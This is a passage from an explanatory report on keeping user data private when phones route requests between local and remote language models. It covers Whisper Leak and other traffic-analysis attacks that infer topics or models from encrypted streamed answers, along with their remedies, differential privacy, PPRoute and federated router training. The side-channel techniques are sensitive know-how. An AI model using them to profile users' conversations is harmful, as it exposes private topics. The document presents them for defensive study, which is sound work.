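The equal-shares defense worked best on single requests. Among requests of similar length, it sends the same share of each topic to the stronger model, choosing the requests the router scored highest. It lowered benchmark accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But it requires knowing each request's topic, and when a quick classifier identified the topics, the defense closed only about half of the gap. A combination of that classifier version and a limit on how far each person's total could drift from half failed all four criteria Chen had set in advance.

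The last defense protects the total number of requests sent to the remote model, but not the log of individual requests. It follows the router's decision on a person's first request, does the opposite of that on the second, and repeats this for every pair. After any even number of requests, exactly half have gone to the remote model, so the total reveals nothing about the router's decisions. But anyone with the full log can ignore every second entry and recover the router's decisions on the rest.

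These defenses suit a phone less well than a gateway. A phone with this router would have to hand off about 52% of medical questions, instead of 19%, to match the rate for other requests. It would disclose the content of many more private questions to hide a pattern that few people could see.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, may infer the topic of a handoff from encrypted traffic, without seeing any log. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not the timing or approximate size of each piece.

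McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted answers reveal a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations among 10,000 times as many others, with no false alarms. They extrapolated this from a test with a much smaller share of unrelated conversations, and real traffic is more varied.

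None of their three remedies stopped the attack. They measured these on GPT-4o mini with a score on which 100% means perfect detection.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake pieces | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The remedies worked less well for GPT-4o mini than for most models. For other models, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted the random-text remedy, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

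An observer may also be able to tell which model answered. Using encrypted traffic, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, picked the correct model out of ten 97.7% of the time and the correct kind of prompt out of six 76.7% of the time. They ran all ten models on their own server and gave the classifier examples from each, so an observer of commercial services would have a harder task.

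Removing the hospital's name from the leave request doesn't prevent these attacks, since the answer still arrives with the rhythm of an email draft. Confidential computing protects the text inside the server but doesn't by itself change the traffic outside. A phone could ask for the whole answer in one piece, which would hide the rhythm but still reveal the length. This would delay the first words of a direct answer, but would add little delay when the local model has to wait for the full answer anyway before putting private details back in.

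### Randomizing the handoff

A phone could also make some handoff decisions at random. *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that predictable decisions can't satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one detail of the input. If adding "lithium" always turns a handoff into a local answer, an observer who knows the rest of the request can tell from the decision whether the request included the word.

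Gaikwad's remedy is the randomized response that Zhan and colleagues apply to the names inside a request. Here ε again controls the noise, and there are only two possible values, so a device that doesn't report the true decision reports the opposite. The observer's advantage over guessing is then at most

tanh(ε/2)

where 0 means no advantage and 1 means certainty. At ε = 1, the device keeps the true decision 73% of the time and the advantage is at most 0.46.

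The protection weakens with each decision because the values of ε add up. Twenty decisions at ε = 1 give a total of 20, and at that total the limit is practically 1. To keep the total at 1, each decision could use only 0.05, and the device would then keep the true decision just 51% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

Changing a log entry is harmless, but it doesn't hide the phone's actual behavior from an observer on the network. To mislead that observer at ε = 1, the phone would have to send out 27% of the requests it meant to keep. Gaikwad's design disguises sensitive words before sending anything, though disguising them would spoil the medicine question. A phone could send a made-up request while answering the real one locally, which would add traffic and computing. Gaikwad tested the design only in a simulation with no real language models, so its effect on answers is unknown.

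### Choosing a model without reading the request

*Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PPRoute, which lets a cloud routing service choose a model while the request stays hidden from the service.

PPRoute uses secure multi-party computation, which splits each number into random-looking shares. For example, if arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 99, one computer could hold 73 and another 47 to represent the number 20, because 73 + 47 = 120, which wraps around to 20. Neither share alone reveals the number. The computers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages.

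That makes ordinary language-model software very slow, because some of its functions need many multiplications. PPRoute replaces two of these functions with a simple operation that turns negative numbers into zero, then retrains the router to make up for the change. This cut the time for one routing decision from 183–199 seconds to 8–10 seconds. The quality of the choices hardly changed on most tests. The largest drop was from 0.515 to 0.504 in a score that combines accuracy and cost.

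Eight seconds is still a long wait before any model starts to answer, and a mobile connection could make it longer. For an on-device assistant, running a small router on the phone would be simpler and just as private. PPRoute makes more sense when the routing company wants to keep its router secret. In either case, the chosen model receives the request. Chen notes that PPRoute doesn't address records of which model was chosen.

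### Learning from requests that stay on phones

Routers increasingly learn their rules from data instead of following hand-written ones, and even a router based on confidence signals needs a well-chosen threshold. The most useful data would be real requests and how well each model answered them, which are also the data users most want to keep private. A company that collected them centrally would receive the medicine question even when the phone had answered it locally. But one person's records are too few to train a good router.

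Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the records. It repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current router to many phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each phone returns the changed router, which is a list of numbers called weights, and keeps the records.
4. The server averages the returned weights and starts the next round.

Phones with more records count for more in the average:

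θ_new = Σ nᵢθᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here θᵢ is a weight from phone i and nᵢ is the number of records that phone trained on. The table shows one weight on three phones. The last two columns show secure aggregation, which keeps the server from seeing any single phone's contribution.

| Phone | Records (n) | Weight (θ) | n × θ | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | +7, +4 | 13 |
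| B | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | −7, +9 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | −4, −9 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | – | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. A and B use 7, A and C use 4, and B and C use 9. The server can't determine what any phone contributed, but the masks cancel in the total, so it can still compute the new weight as 50 / 100 = 0.5. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and must handle phones that disconnect halfway through.

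The total can still reveal something about one person, especially in a small group. Differential privacy limits this by first capping each phone's contribution, for example at 20, which would reduce C's 30 to 20. The system then adds random noise large enough to hide whether any one phone took part. The method needs many participants because noise that typically shifts the total by 20 would move the three-phone average by 0.2, making it useless, but would move an average over a million records by only 0.00002.

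*Privacy-Preserving FL for Agent Systems* (2026), a draft proposal for AI agents used by different organizations, combines all three techniques because each covers a different risk. Federated learning keeps the raw records where they are, secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and differential privacy limits what the combined result reveals.

Phone makers already use these techniques on a large scale. Google trains the word predictions in its Gboard keyboard with federated learning. In 2023 its researchers reported that they had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy, two of them also with secure aggregation. In 2021 Apple described a system for tuning models across users' devices, with speech recognition and news recommendations as examples. In 2025 it explained how it finds popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Phones whose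 owners share analytics report whether a given phrase has appeared on them, and they add noise to their reports. Neither company appears to have said that it trains a handoff router this way.

### Routers and permission predictors trained this way

In *Federate the Router*, Askin, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first federated training of language-model routers. They simulated 10 clients with different mixes of questions and 11 models to choose from. Each client had a result from only one model for each question, as a real user usually would.

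Researchers trained two routers, a small neural network and a simpler one that groups similar questions. In the simpler one, each client sends the server the centers of its groups. The server merges these into shared groups, and the clients report each model's average accuracy and cost within them. A new question goes to the model with the best record in the nearest group.

| Router | Trained on one client's data | Federated |
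|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Grouping | 65.5% | 74.7% |

The figures are average accuracy across a range of budgets, on questions from all the clients. In this test, the federated routers were almost exactly as accurate as routers trained on everyone's data in one place. But the test had only ten simulated clients, far fewer than a phone maker would have, and the main experiments used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise, which could lower accuracy.

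The shared router can work poorly for an unusual user. When the clients' questions were extremely different, some clients did better with a local router, a neural network trained only on their own data. Askin and colleagues largely fixed this by averaging the two routers' estimates, giving more weight to the router with the smaller past error. If the shared router's average error is 0.3 and the local router's is 0.1, the local estimate gets a weight of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

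The router estimates accuracy and cost separately, so each user can decide how much cost matters without retraining it. A phone could treat the exposure of private data as part of the cost, so that one user's phone sends fewer private requests to the remote model than another's while both use the same trained router.

Federated learning can also predict permission choices. The predictor that Wu and colleagues built relied partly on decisions collected from similar users. In *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning*, Brandão, Mendes and Vilela (2022) instead grouped people with similar habits without showing the server anyone's answers to permission requests. They used 65,261 answers from 93 Android users.

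Their predictor was right 88% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.90. They call this comparable to central training, but the central score, also 0.90, comes from another study with different users. People allowed 66% of the requests, so a rule that always predicts "allow" would already have an F1 score of about 0.80, if "allow" is the answer to detect. The predictor did worse for people who refused most requests, and they may care most about its mistakes. No similar predictor from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published.

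### Results a phone never sees

A keyboard that predicts the next word gets the right answer as soon as the user types it, but a router usually gets no such feedback. If the phone answers a question about ibuprofen itself, it has no record of whether the remote model would have done better. The user may not notice a wrong answer either, so the phone could record it as a success.

Records from other people's phones can fill some of these gaps, which is one reason federated training helped in Askin and colleagues' test. But if every phone handles questions about drug interactions on the device, no phone has a remote result for them. Askin and colleagues' theoretical limit on the grouping router's errors depends on the smallest number of results for any model in any group. When that number is zero, the limit gives no guarantee, however many phones take part.

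The results that phones do have can also mislead. Suppose the local model correctly answers 90% of the easy requests it keeps, while the remote model correctly answers 60% of the hard ones it receives. Comparing these rates would make the local model look better, even if it would have answered only 30% of the hard requests correctly. Askin and colleagues' analysis of the grouping router avoids this problem by assuming that the choice of model in the training data doesn't depend on the question. That assumption fails for data from a working router, which chooses a model based on the question.

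A phone could correct for this by sending a few randomly chosen requests that it would otherwise keep. If it sent 2% of them, someone whose phone keeps 14 of 20 daily requests would disclose about two extra requests a week just to train the router. Limiting the experiment to harmless requests would avoid that exposure, but the router would learn nothing about medical ones. The maker could use invented medical questions or ask volunteers instead.

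### What shared updates can leak

A phone's update depends on its records, so it can reveal something about them. If a model has separate weights for each word, normally only phones whose records contain "lithium" will change the weights for that word. Askin and colleagues' router groups questions, and when a group contains only one question, the group's center is that question's numerical representation. A server that received this center could compare it with the representations of likely medical questions.

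Secure aggregation would stop the server from linking an update to one phone, and differential privacy would limit what the combined updates reveal by adding noise. But the noise hides rare cases best, which also makes them the hardest to learn from. If only a few people ask about lithium and painkillers, a router with strong privacy protection may learn almost nothing from their questions.

All of these techniques protect the records used for training, but not the requests that the trained router sends to a remote model. If it sends the medicine question to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the details about the operation and the lithium, as it would with any other router. Better training could increase the number of medical questions that leave the phone if the records show that the local model often gets them wrong.
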